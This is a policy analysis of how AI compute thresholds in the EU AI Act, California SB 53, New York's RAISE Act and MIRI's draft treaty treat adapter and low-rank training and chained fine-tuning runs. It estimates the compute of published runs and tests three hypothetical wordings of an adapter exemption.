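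Other methods achieve similar savings. In *Partial Parameter Updates for Efficient Distributed Training*, Filippova, Katharopoulos and colleagues (2025) at Apple trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on 32 machines. Each machine updated a fixed subset of the weights and froze the rest between synchronizations. The method matched the perplexity of earlier low-communication methods given the same number of tokens and the same network traffic, with less memory and fewer FLOP. As in adapter training, most of the model is frozen on each machine, but the method uses no adapters and does not limit rank.

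*From $O(mn)$ to $O(r^2)$* (2026) applies two-sided low-rank compression, as in GaLore's formal definition, to the data sent between processors. For the example 4,096 by 4,096 matrix at rank 1,024, this means sending about one million numbers instead of 16.8 million.

### How much compute the published runs used

A common estimate of training compute is six operations per parameter per token, two for the forward pass and four for the backward pass. For a mixture of experts, the estimate includes only the parameters active for each token. The table applies this estimate to the published runs and compares the results with 10²⁵ FLOP, the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk.

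| Run | Active parameters | Tokens | Estimated FLOP | Runs of this size in 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightningLM 120B, adapter stage | 5.9B | 2.7B | 1 × 10²⁰ | 100,000 |
| ReLoRA 1.3B | 1.3B | 23.1B | 1.8 × 10²⁰ | 56,000 |
| GaLore 7B | 7B | 19.7B | 8 × 10²⁰ | 12,000 |
| LightningLM, all four stages | 1.8B to 5.9B | about 64B | about 1.2 × 10²¹ | 8,000 |
| *GaLore 2* 7B | 7B | 500B | 2.1 × 10²² | 480 |

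These figures are rough. Counting six operations overstates the work in an adapter phase, which saves up to a third by skipping the gradient of the frozen weights. LightningLM loses much of that saving because it recomputes intermediate results during the backward pass instead of storing them. The total for all four LightningLM stages also assumes that the 9B run used the batch sizes listed for its main phases throughout. Such errors might change a figure by a third or a half, which is small compared with the gap to 10²⁵.

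The 120B model has the most parameters of any model in the table, but its adapter stage used the least compute. At the published speed, the machine that trained it would need more than 500 years to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. Adapters let a developer fit a large model into little memory, but training it on trillions of tokens would still take a great many processors.

The largest ordinary runs are much larger than any of these. *BOOST* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, using 30.8 million H100 processor-hours. By the same formula, the run took about 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly 1,700 times as much as the *GaLore 2* run. Llama 3.1 dates from 2024, and today's leading models are larger.

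One reason for the gap is that much of the research has used models small enough to fit on one processor. Wang and colleagues say that researchers have explored much of low-rank pretraining only at small scale, for example below seven billion parameters. With larger models, several processors have to share the work on each matrix. This is a disadvantage for models built from thin matrices, because each pair adds another point where the processors must exchange results. Wang and colleagues calculate that, for these models, the standard way of dividing the work moves 5 to 6.5 times as much data per block as it does for an ordinary model.

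They avoid most of this traffic by having the processors exchange results where the network is narrowest. With this method, low-rank models trained 1.46 to 1.91 times faster than full-rank ones in their tests. The technique applies to models such as CoLA, which consist entirely of thin matrices, and doesn't carry over directly to ReLoRA, where every adapter sits beside a full frozen matrix.

*GaLore 2* shows a frontier developer, Meta, testing low-rank pretraining at a meaningful size. The paper presents the run as a demonstration that the method scales and reports no released Meta model trained this way. Any developer could try the method, since GaLore is already available in PyTorch and in Hugging Face's training software. However, published papers are a poor guide to what the leading companies do internally. Shravan makes the same complaint about growing large models from small ones, which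 many laboratories do but few explain.

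## What laws and treaty drafts say about fine-tuning and chained runs

The EU's AI Act, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the draft treaty published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) contain no exemption for adapter training. Their definitions don't use the words "adapter", "LoRA" or "low-rank". An adapter exemption is therefore hypothetical today.

All four texts treat fine-tuning as part of training and count operations rather than trained weights. Using an adapter therefore lowers the count only by the operations it skips, and the memory it saves makes no difference. The texts differ on whether a later run's operations are added to an earlier run's total. The table also includes the European Commission's guidelines on the AI Act, a revoked American executive order and a vetoed Californian bill, all of which bear on this point.

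| Text | Status in October 2026 | Main limits | Does compute add up across runs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | Over 10²⁵ FLOP, presumed systemic risk | Yes, for one provider's model |
| Commission guidelines | Published, not binding | A modifier takes on a provider's duties above one third of the original compute | Open for repeated modifications |
| California SB 53 | In force | Over 10²⁶ | Yes, for one developer |
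| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Over 10²⁶ | Yes, for one developer or a group acting in concert |
| Executive Order 14110 | Revoked in 2025 | Over 10²⁶ | Unclear |
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | Over 10²⁶, or 3 × 10²⁵ of fine-tuning on a model already covered | Only in part |
| MIRI draft treaty | Proposal | Ban above 10²⁴, or 10²³ for post-training; approval needed above 10²² | No, each run has its own limit |

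### The EU's cumulative count

Article 51(2) of the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, and so poses systemic risk, when the cumulative computation used for its training exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The model's provider must then evaluate it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. Under Recital 111, the total includes the computation behind any activity meant to make the model more capable "prior to deployment". The recital's examples are pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. Recitals aren't binding, but courts use them to interpret a law.

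An adapter run that improves a model fits that description, whatever the adapter's rank. If a provider built a model through 100 adapter runs of 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP each, the total would be 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the presumption would apply, even though no single run came near the threshold.

The words "prior to deployment" leave some doubt about whether training after release counts, but the Commission's guidelines largely remove it. According to a summary by the law firm Orrick, *EU Commission* (2025), any further development by the original provider, or on its behalf, is part of the same model's lifecycle, whether it happens before or after release. A provider therefore can't restart the compute count by publishing a model between two runs.

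The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) have limited legal force because, as they acknowledge, only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission will still base its own enforcement on them. They set a lower indicative threshold of 10²³ FLOP, above which a model that generates language, or makes images or video from text, normally counts as general-purpose. The largest published low-rank run, in *GaLore 2*, used about a fifth of that.

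The Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk on criteria other than training compute, and a model trained with less than 10²³ FLOP still counts as general-purpose if it exceptionally shows the generality that the Act describes. The Commission therefore has a way to apply the rules to a model whose compute record is incomplete or disputed.

### The one-third test for companies that modify a model

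A company that modifies somebody else's model becomes a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), the Commission judges this case by case, but generally presumes a significant change when the modification uses more than one third of the original model's training compute. If the modifier doesn't know that amount and can't estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for any other general-purpose model, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*.

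In its *General FAQ*, the European Commission says that those who modify a model become providers only in exceptional cases, and it expects the high threshold to exclude most fine-tuning and adaptation. This is the closest thing in current European rules to an adapter exemption. But the threshold is based on compute, so a large adapter run is treated the same as a full-rank run of the same size.

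The test can still allow a lot of training. Llama 3.1's 405-billion-parameter model took roughly 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP by the estimate given earlier, so another company modifying it would have to use more than 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to pass the one-third mark. That exceeds the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold above which a model trained from scratch is presumed to pose systemic risk, and it is almost 600 times the compute of the *GaLore 2* run. The Commission could find a significant change below the one-third mark, since the mark is only an indication.

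Successive modifications are harder to classify. Suppose a company takes a model trained with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and adapts it in four rounds of 10²⁴ each. Each round uses 11% of the original compute, well under the one-third threshold, but the four together use 44%. It is sensible to add up rounds that belong to one project, because the underlying test is whether the model has changed significantly, and the final model reflects all four rounds. Drafters could make this certain by writing it into the rule.

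A threshold set as a fraction also resets when a model changes hands. If each company in a line measured its own work against the version it received, and each added just under a third, 16 companies could raise the compute from 10²³ to almost 10²⁵ without any of them crossing the threshold. Nobody is likely to organise this, but the same arithmetic applies to any rule that measures each modification against the previous version without keeping a running total.

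According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, a modifier who passes the test must provide documentation, a training-data summary and a copyright policy, each covering only the added compute and data. But if the model has systemic risk, the modifier has to meet all the systemic-risk obligations and notify the Commission.

### California and New York count one developer's work

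California enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. The statute, archived by AGORA as *California SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The count includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to a preceding foundation model.

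Compute from a chain of adapter runs by one developer therefore counts cumulatively toward the threshold. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* also reads the threshold as cumulative compute from initial training and later changes. The text covers *any* subsequent fine-tuning, and the word "other" in "other material modifications" suggests that the legislature already regarded fine-tuning as material. Both points weigh against the argument that each short adapter run is immaterial.

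The duties fall on a frontier developer, which the statute defines more narrowly as a person who has trained a frontier model, or begun to, and who has used or intends to use enough computing power on that model to meet the 10²⁶ threshold. Somebody who adds 3 × 10²⁵ operations to another company's 2 × 10²⁶ model may therefore hold a frontier model without being a frontier developer. Because the definition includes intended use, a developer who plans to spend 2 × 10²⁶ operations on one model in many instalments is covered from the first, although a regulator might struggle to prove the plan.

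SB 53 also requires a transparency report when a frontier developer deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue including affiliates, must publish a framework explaining how they decide when a modification is substantial. A large developer will therefore mostly set its own test for whether merging an adapter into a released model requires a new report. That discretion applies to reports on individual versions and doesn't change the compute count.

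New York's Governor signed the original RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a law-firm alert. The original covered models that used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million in compute. It also covered any model derived from a frontier model by knowledge distillation, which means training one model to imitate another. The amendment brought the act close to California's SB 53. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the amendment dropped the cost test and the distillation rule and took its new definition of a frontier model almost word for word from SB 53.

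The New York State Senate's bill, the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, defines a person to include a "group of persons acting in concert". California's definitions have no equivalent, and they combine affiliates' revenue but not their compute. If several related companies each did part of a model's training, New York could rely on the plain wording of its bill to treat them as a single developer and add up their compute. A Californian official would need another argument, for example that one company had directed all the work.

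Both states define a model weight as a numerical parameter that training adjusts and that helps determine how inputs become outputs. An adapter's parameters meet that definition whether or not they are merged into the base model.

New York's exceptions depend on who trains the model and why, not on the training method. The act exempts the Empire AI consortium, and accredited colleges and universities in the state when they carry out academic research on AI models. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that companies that only use, license, host or build applications on other developers' models also fall outside the act, because they aren't frontier developers.

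### Two American texts that left fine-tuning unsettled

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, required reports on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, until the Secretary of Commerce set more detailed technical conditions. It didn't specify whether fine-tuning counted. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) points out that a developer could therefore take a model below the threshold, continue training it on general data with an amount of compute also below the threshold, and end up with a model that would have required a report if trained in one run.

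Their example does not involve low-rank training, and the gap was just as large for ordinary training. In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed reporting rules in *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*. President Trump revoked the executive order behind the proposal in January 2025.

California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024, set a separate threshold for fine-tuning. A fine-tuned model would have become a new covered model if the developer started from a covered model, used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and spent more than $10 million. Below that threshold it would have been a "derivative". The rule didn't address long fine-tuning of a model that had never been covered, so whether the bill applied to a chain of runs that began with a small model would have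 depended on how a court read the general words "trained using".

The bill also defined fine-tuning as adjusting the model weights of a trained model by exposing it to additional data. An unmerged adapter leaves the trained weights unchanged and adds new ones beside them. A developer could have argued that this wasn't fine-tuning under the bill, even though merging the same adapter plainly would have been. No court will decide the point, but the definition is an example of how a text can leave a gap for adapters without mentioning them.

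### MIRI's draft treaty sets a limit for each run

The most detailed proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at MIRI, a research institute that wants governments to halt the development of AI far beyond human ability. The agreement would begin with the United States and China and cover all training above set limits, with inspectors to verify compliance.

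Article II defines a training run as "any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters", including pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. This covers adapter training, because an adapter's weights are parameters. The draft also counts operations at half precision or in the format actually used, whichever total is higher, so training in a smaller number format doesn't reduce the count.

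Article IV then sets the limits.

```
below 10²² FLOP            no approval needed
10²² to 10²⁴               report beforehand, inspectors must approve
above 10²⁴                 banned
above 10²³, post-training  banned
```

Post-training means any run after a model's pre-training, plus any training of a model that existed before the agreement. Scher and colleagues at MIRI chose the lower limit with those existing models in mind. They estimate that by mid-2025 developers had trained 50 to 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and anyone can download the weights of many of them. An agreement can't realistically stop people from using those models, but it can stop large modifications. The reasoning behind an adapter exemption is the opposite. Heim and Koessler would leave fine-tuning out because it usually adds so little, whereas Scher and colleagues give it the tighter limit because it starts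 from a model that is already capable.

The ban applies to "any training run" above the limit, and neither article requires successive runs to be added together. Ten post-training runs of 9 × 10²² FLOP would total 9 × 10²³, nine times the post-training limit, though each run would be under it. An inspector could argue that the phrase "any computational process" covers a planned series of runs, and the report's summary describes the restriction as applying to *total* training FLOP. But a state accused of a violation would cite the article itself, which is less clear.

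The approval procedure narrows the gap. Before each of those ten runs, the developer would have to hand over all the training code, give access to all the data and estimate the FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would have to approve the run in writing, and the treaty's technical body could ask for copies of the model during training. Inspectors would see that each run started from the previous run's output, and either country could refuse to approve the next one. Another version of the article, on the companion website to the 2025 book If Anyone Builds It, is looser because 30 days without a response from the treaty's agency counts as approval unless the agency asks for more time.

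The technical body could exempt adapter training in two ways without an amendment to the article. It may authorise carve-outs for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that its Director-General considers safe, though either the United States or China could veto one. It also keeps a whitelist of permitted training techniques for runs above 10²², but adding ReLoRA or GaLore to it would only permit the method's use. A carve-out for adapter training would raise or remove the limits, and its effect would depend on how the technical body worded it.

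### Chip limits and the 2026 memory criterion

Runs below 10²² FLOP need no approval, so 100 of them could add up, unreported, to 10²⁴ FLOP, the level at which the draft bans training. To limit this, the draft requires any group of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s to be kept in a declared, monitored facility. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take 7.3 days to perform 10²² training operations and about two years to reach 10²⁴. A developer using unregistered chips is therefore limited to about 5 × 10²³ operations a year, regardless of the number of runs.

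This limit in effect counts compute across successive runs, so no one has to define where one run ends and the next begins. It assumes that the developer stays on one small cluster, so a network of many small clusters could get around it. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (April 2026) described this weakness. The treaty draft already banned networked training across small sites, but each site was below the registration limit, and an owner caught with one could deny that it was part of a larger network.

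MIRI responded by adding a memory criterion, which the published text of the draft treaty now includes. A cluster has to be registered if it exceeds *either* the computing power or the memory of 16 H100s (1,280 GB, at 80 GB each). According to MIRI's simulations, the change nearly doubles the cost of a secret frontier-scale run and forces the developer to spread it over five times as many sites.

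A memory limit works best against methods that need a lot of memory. At 16 bytes per weight, the upper figure in Ranganath's survey, full-rank training of an 80-billion-parameter model would need 1,280 GB, not counting intermediate results. Adapters and compressed gradients need less, and Shravan's adapter stage for a 120-billion-parameter model ran on a single machine with eight processors. Low-rank training doesn't get around the draft's limit on computing power, so a small cluster using it would still take years to reach 10²⁴ operations.

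### Proposals for counting cumulative compute

To separate ordinary fine-tuning from retraining that is called fine-tuning, Pistillo and Villalobos would count fine-tuning toward the threshold only when it exceeds 15% of the compute used to train the original model. The figure comes from the Chinchilla scaling law, in which the loss falls roughly with the 0.15th power of compute, so a 2% improvement needs about 14.4% more compute. They treat 2% as the smallest improvement that can be reliably distinguished from noise, and round 14.4% up to 15% to avoid counting fine-tuning that changes little.

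The rule would add up the compute from each round of fine-tuning and count all of it once the total passes 15%. This covers the chained runs that the one-third test misses, since two rounds at 10% each would count. A single round at 10% would not, so a model that used 9.5 × 10²⁵ operations in training and another 10% in fine-tuning would exceed 10²⁶ in total without being covered. This small gap seems acceptable because the rule excludes the great majority of adapter jobs, and the 15% limit keeps the gap from growing.

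They also suggest adjusting the compute count when a developer reuses or enlarges an existing model. They estimate that model expansion, which grows a trained model into a bigger one, saves 20% to 76% of training compute. LightningLM, for example, was expanded from 1.8 billion to 120 billion parameters. On a simple reading, a regulator would multiply the recorded compute by between 1.25 and about 4 to find the equivalent run from scratch. Two honest assessors could therefore reach figures for the same model that differ threefold, whereas a plain total of operations requires no estimate of what the developer saved.

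Anthony Aguirre, who leads the Future of Life Institute, has proposed a stricter rule under which a fine-tuned model inherits the compute of its base model. A proposal on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers publish, would count all the computation in a model's causal history. Both would remove any advantage from dividing a run, since the total for the twentieth adapter in a chain would include the compute of the base model and the nineteen adapters before it. Read literally, the LessWrong proposal would also count the computation behind a teacher model or synthetic training data. The EU's recital already counts synthetic data generation when it is part of a model's own development.

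Full inheritance would cover far more than chained runs. An afternoon of adapter training on the largest Llama 3.1 model would produce a model with a count of 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, above the EU's threshold. If duties depended on that count, thousands of hobbyists and small companies would have to give a regulator a systemic-risk assessment. California avoids this by basing a person's duties on the compute that the person has used or intends to use. A treaty could do the same, or it could exclude small additions by size, as Pistillo and Villalobos do. Excluding adapter training by name would be simpler to write and more popular, but it is the only one of these options that puts no limit on the amount of compute.

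## Three wordings of an adapter exemption, tested against the two methods

No law in force exempts adapter training, so the three wordings tested here are hypothetical. To spare ordinary adapter users, a legislature could count only changes to the base weights as training, exempt runs that train a small share of a model's parameters, or exempt adapter runs below a compute cap. The table shows the effect of each wording if a court applied it literally.

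| Wording | ReLoRA | GaLore | Stack of unmerged adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only changes to base weights count | Counts at each merge | Counts at every step | Never counts |
| Runs that train a small share of parameters are exempt | Counts in small models, may be exempt in very wide ones | Counts | Depends on whether finished adapters count |
| Adapter runs below a compute cap are exempt | Exempt if each cycle is a separate run | Counts, unless its developer writes it as an adapter | Exempt if each adapter is a separate run |

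None of the three wordings exempts ReLoRA's full-rank warm start.

### Only changes to base weights count

Keeping a trained adapter in a separate file leaves the original model unchanged, so it seems natural to say that no new model exists. Many developers keep adapters separate because, as Thinking Machines points out, they are quick to load and to move between machines. An unmerged adapter therefore isn't evidence that its developer wants to avoid a rule.

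This wording does not exempt GaLore, because GaLore changes the base weights at every step. ReLoRA changes them only when it merges, which it did three times in the standard set-up's 15,000 adapter steps, so the drafter has to decide how much compute to count as part of a merge. Computing BA for the example 4,096 by 4,096 matrix at rank 128 takes about 2.1 billion multiplications, as many as training an adapter on that matrix with 59 tokens. At the recommended intervals, the largest ReLoRA run would have processed more than a billion tokens between merges. If only the operations that change the base weights counted, the total would leave out almost all of the run's compute.

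A drafter could add that merging an adapter counts all the compute spent training it toward the model's total. ReLoRA's compute would then count in full, but only after each round of adapter training had finished, which is too late for a duty to notify a regulator before training. A stack of unmerged adapters would still never count, even though it computes the same function as the merged model. A tall stack is slower to run, so a company with many customers would want to merge, but a laboratory using the model internally might not mind the slowdown.

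Even the moment of merging is less definite than it sounds. Cherniuk, Mikhalev and Oseledets (2023), in *Run LoRA Run*, compared two ways of passing an input X through a layer with an adapter. (They write the adapter as AB, with the input on the left.)

```
usual order:     XW + (XA)B
merged order:    X(W + AB)
```

The second order adds the adapter to the base weights in a temporary matrix at every step. Engineers tend to avoid it because that matrix is as large as W, but it can need less arithmetic with big batches because the software computes AB only once per batch. Cherniuk and colleagues wrote software that automatically picks the most efficient order, and it sped up training by up to 28%. Under the second order, the processor works with merged weights, but the stored W never changes. A developer and a regulator could reasonably disagree about whether such a run "changes the base weights",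 and the answer might depend on the batch size.

Current European guidance raises a similar question. For a model without systemic risk, the European Commission defines training compute as the compute "directly contributing to parameter updates in the model". There is only a weak argument that this definition excludes adapter training because it updates the adapter's parameters and not the model's. The Commission treats fine-tuning as one way of modifying a model, and the adapter is part of the modified model. To decide whether a model poses systemic risk, the Commission uses a broader definition that includes all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, so the argument does not apply.

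The most obvious fix for the first wording, counting the training of any parameter that helps determine the model's output, would remove the exemption because it covers all adapters, whether merged, unmerged or temporarily merged. California and New York define a model weight in a similar way.

### Runs that train a small share of the parameters

Adapters for ordinary fine-tuning often amount to 1% or 2% of a model's parameters, so a drafter might exempt any run that trains less than, say, 5% of the parameters. Lialin and colleagues report how many parameters ReLoRA trained at any one time, including the embeddings and normalization layers.

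| Model | 60M | 130M | 250M | 350M | 1.3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix width | 512 | 768 | 768 | 1,024 | 2,048 |
| Parameters in training | 43M | 72M | 99M | 125M | 250M |
| Share of the model | 72% | 55% | 40% | 36% | 19% |

All of these runs are far above 5%, but the share falls as models get wider. An adapter of rank r on an N by N matrix holds 2rN numbers out of N², a share of 2r/N. At rank 128 this is 12.5% for a matrix 2,048 wide, 6.3% at 4,096, 3.1% at 8,192 and 1.6% at 16,384. A 5% limit would therefore exempt the recipe in larger models, at widths of 8,192 and above, but not at 4,096. Nobody has shown that rank 128 is enough at such widths, but low shares already occur in practice. The expert adapters in Shravan's 120-billion-parameter model hold 1.9% of its parameters.

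The answer also depends on what a regulator measures. A rank-128 adapter for a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix has about 6% as many parameters as the matrix, but 32 such adapters trained in succession have twice as many. If the test counts parameters changed, ReLoRA can reach 100% after one cycle, because a single merge can alter every entry of the base matrix. For the test to work, a drafter must therefore apply it to the whole series of runs, which requires the same record of earlier training as a compute total would.

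GaLore trains 100% of the weights it is applied to. Its adapter form makes the same updates between refreshes but trains only a quarter as many numbers for the example matrix at rank 1,024.

Reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers and training rewards the good ones, is a bigger problem for this wording than either pretraining method. Thinking Machines found that adapters matched full fine-tuning on mathematics tasks even at rank 1. For Llama 3.1 8B, a rank-1 adapter has about three million parameters, or 0.04% of the model. They attribute the result to how little information the training has to store. In the kind of reinforcement learning they tested, an attempt thousands of tokens long yields roughly one bit (whether the answer was right), while ordinary text yields about one bit per token. They predict that an adapter could reproduce DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model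 trained on 5.3 million attempts, but they did not test this, and the experiments they describe used far smaller models. If the prediction holds, a developer could use a very large amount of compute for reinforcement learning while training well under 1% of the parameters. A regulator could estimate a run's memory needs from the share of parameters in training, but could infer almost nothing from it about how much compute the run uses or what the model gains.

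### Adapter runs below a compute cap

A compute cap at least measures the right quantity, but it is weak if it applies to each run separately, whatever the training method. Developers regularly save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights and optimizer state, so that they can resume the same training after a crash. They could therefore easily describe any project as several runs, each with its own cap.

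Low-rank methods matter only if adapter runs get a higher cap than other runs, or no cap. For example, a project might take 10²⁵ FLOP with full-rank training and 7.3 × 10²⁴ with rank-128 adapters on matrices 4,096 wide, not counting the warm start.

| Cap on each run | Full-rank runs needed | Adapter runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10²³ for all training | 100 | 73 |
| 10²³ in general, 10²⁴ for adapters | 100 | 8 |
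| 10²³ in general, none for adapters | 100 | 1 |

Calling the project adapter training makes little difference under a uniform cap, but under the last rule it would mean that a regulator receives no filing. ReLoRA could also be split into separate jobs at its restarts without changing its normal procedure, since each restart already discards most of the optimizer state and raises the learning rate from zero.

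This wording also needs a definition of an adapter, which a uniform cap does not. A definition based on a frozen base matrix would treat GaLore differently from its equivalent adapter form.

### How much compute low-rank training saves

The 7.3 × 10²⁴ in this example comes from Thinking Machines' count of multiplications for a square matrix of width N with a rank-R adapter, as a share of the multiplications in full training.

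```
(2N² + 6NR) / 3N²  =  2/3 + 2R/N
```

The second term is the computation the adapter adds, so the saving is always less than a third and disappears when the rank reaches a sixth of the width. The formulas of Cherniuk and colleagues allow an order of operations that takes less computation for large batches, with a second term of 4R/3N. The table applies both versions to rank 128, which most of the ReLoRA experiments used.

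| Width of a square matrix | Usual order, share of full-rank arithmetic | Cheaper order |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 117% | 100% |
| 768 | 100% | 89% |
| 1,024 | 92% | 83% |
| 2,048 | 79% | 75% |
| 4,096 | 73% | 71% |
| 16,384 | 68% | 68% |

The method saved memory, but for the smallest ReLoRA models, adapter training in the usual order saved no arithmetic on the square matrices. At a width of 512, it needed more arithmetic than full-rank training. Feed-forward matrices are longer on one side, so an adapter adds somewhat less arithmetic there.

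ReLoRA's warm start reduces the saving further. If the first third of a 10²⁵ FLOP run is full-rank and the rest trains rank-128 adapters on matrices 4,096 wide, the total is about 8.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. GaLore computes the full gradient and adds about 0.5% for the projection, so its total stays at about 10²⁵ FLOP, not counting the compute needed to refresh the projection.

These figures assume the same number of tokens. In the 1.3-billion-parameter comparison, however, ReLoRA processed nearly 50% more tokens than full-rank training and still ended with a slightly higher perplexity. Although its adapter steps took less compute, it used roughly a quarter more FLOP in total. At least in that experiment, switching to ReLoRA would have made it harder for a developer to stay under a compute threshold.

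A saving of up to a third is also close to the error that the European Commission already allows, since it accepts any estimate of training compute that the provider believes is accurate within 30%. The Commission describes two ways to make the estimate. The provider can multiply the number of chips by the time they ran, their peak speed and their average utilisation, or, for an ordinary dense language model, estimate six operations per parameter per token. That formula counts *all* the parameters, so freezing weights in an adapter run doesn't lower the estimate.

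The choice between the two methods could matter for a project that would take between 10²⁵ and 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP with full-rank training. A run that would take 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP at full rank would take about 9.5 × 10²⁴ if done entirely with rank-128 adapters on matrices 4,096 wide. That is just under the European threshold, but the six-operation formula would still give 1.3 × 10²⁵. A drafter can remove this discrepancy by requiring the formula for adapter runs. Outside this range, a large run falls on the same side of the threshold under either method, whatever its developer calls it.

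### When each step is compared only with the last

A cap can also be a fraction of the earlier training compute, as in the Commission's one-third test. Suppose each modification adds just under a third of the compute used to train the version it starts from.

```
compute after n steps  =  C × (4/3)ⁿ
(4/3)⁸ ≈ 10
```

Eight steps, each below the one-third threshold, multiply the compute about tenfold. Starting from a model of 10²⁴ FLOP, the first step adds 3.3 × 10²³ and the eighth adds 2.5 × 10²⁴. The eighth step uses two and a half times the compute of the first model's entire training, but still less than a third of the total compute used before that step. A lower threshold only slows the growth. At 15%, the figure proposed by Pistillo and Villalobos, the same tenfold increase would take 17 steps. However, they would add up successive rounds, so the second step would trigger their rule.

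Comparing every step with the first model also helps. The second step in the example adds 4.4 × 10²³ FLOP, or 44% of the original compute, which exceeds the one-third limit. With each step capped at a third of the original compute, reaching ten times that compute would take at least 27 steps. A fixed comparison without a running total is therefore much stronger than a moving one, but it still leaves a gap.

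The guidelines rule out the moving comparison for a model's own developer, since all of the developer's later work counts as development of the same model. The European Commission chose this broad definition because techniques such as distillation and the merging of model weights make it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins. Whether a modifier is independent of the developer depends on the facts of each case, and the Commission suggests that control over the weights may be an important factor.

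That leaves chains of independent companies. For them, the test compares the modification with the training compute of the "original model", which the guidelines don't define. A company at the fifth link could argue that the version it received is its original model. The better reading is that the term means the model of the last company that counted as a provider. An insignificant modification creates no new provider, so after four of them in a row the original would still be the first provider's model. The Commission's reasoning also supports this reading. It wants modifiers of systemic-risk models to take on duties because the original provider can't foresee how a large modification changes the risk, and the provider can foresee less as the total change from its own model grows.

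The fixed limits for modifiers that don't know the original compute can't compound in this way. Once a modifier becomes a provider, it must also include the compute used to produce any existing weights it built on in the cumulative count when it checks whether its model poses systemic risk.

The guidelines never mention a chain of modifications, so all of this is interpretation, based on the July 2025 text. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) dates guidelines on the same subject to 18 July 2026. That may be a mistake, since it is exactly a year after the date of the known text, but a drafter should check for a newer version before relying on the wording.

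### Cumulative compute with a named base model

Requiring a developer to name the model it started from and to add up the compute of its own runs would fix all three wordings. The exemption would then not depend on whether the developer merged its adapters, how many parameters it trained or where it stopped between runs. Every run in the record would also be compared with the same base model.

For a large developer, the extra work is small. The European Commission already expects providers to estimate their cumulative compute before the large pre-training run starts and, if the estimate is below the threshold, to keep tracking the total throughout the model's life. The estimates use chip-hours and token counts, which a company needs for its own budgeting. Providers don't have to count evaluations or failed experiments that produced only lessons for the staff.

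The burden rises quickly outside that group. Pistillo and Villalobos counted more than 80,000 fine-tuned or modified versions of Llama on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, at the end of 2024. They conclude that a rule covering all fine-tuning would be impractical to enforce. They are probably right, because a regulator with 80,000 lineage records would struggle to find the few that matter.

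Provenance is even harder to establish, because some companies don't publish their training compute and people share models without saying where they came from. Others average the weights of several models, and the guidelines then require the provider to include the training of every one of them. An honest developer whose base model has already passed through several hands may be unable to do this. Treating an unknown base as above the threshold would penalize that developer for information others didn't provide, while counting it as zero would give an advantage to anyone who lost the records. The Commission's fixed fallback limits for modifiers avoid both problems, and a public list of compute estimates for widely used base models would reduce the number of unknowns.

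A relative limit could also catch small developers. Pistillo and Villalobos argue that their 15% rule would spare them, since a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP costs around $100 million and 15% of that is $15 million. At the same price per operation, a 10²³ FLOP model costs about $100,000, and a third of that is $33,000, which a start-up or a university group could easily spend on a modification. The Commission defends the relative limit on the grounds that a given change takes more compute in a larger model, and it keeps the resulting duties light. Under a treaty with licences and inspections, a percentage alone would be too harsh, so the rule would also need an absolute minimum below which nobody has to keep records.

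### The case for treating adapters lightly

Adapters matter most to people with little hardware. According to Thinking Machines, fine-tuning all of a model's weights usually takes about ten times as many processors as running the model, while training an adapter takes only slightly more than running it. Paperwork on adapter training would therefore fall mostly on people who can't afford to fine-tune all the weights. The European Commission defends its one-third test on similar grounds.

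A second argument is that a single adapter can absorb only a limited amount of information. Thinking Machines cite research showing that a network can store about two bits per parameter, and they estimate that ordinary text contains around one bit per token. A fairly large adapter, at rank 256 on every layer of Llama 3.1 8B, has 0.7 billion parameters. By this measure it would fill up after about 1.4 billion tokens, and one training pass over that much text takes roughly 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. They warn that memorising text takes more capacity than learning from it, so useful datasets can be larger. Even if the estimate is ten times too low, the training uses one twenty-thousandth of 10²⁵ FLOP.

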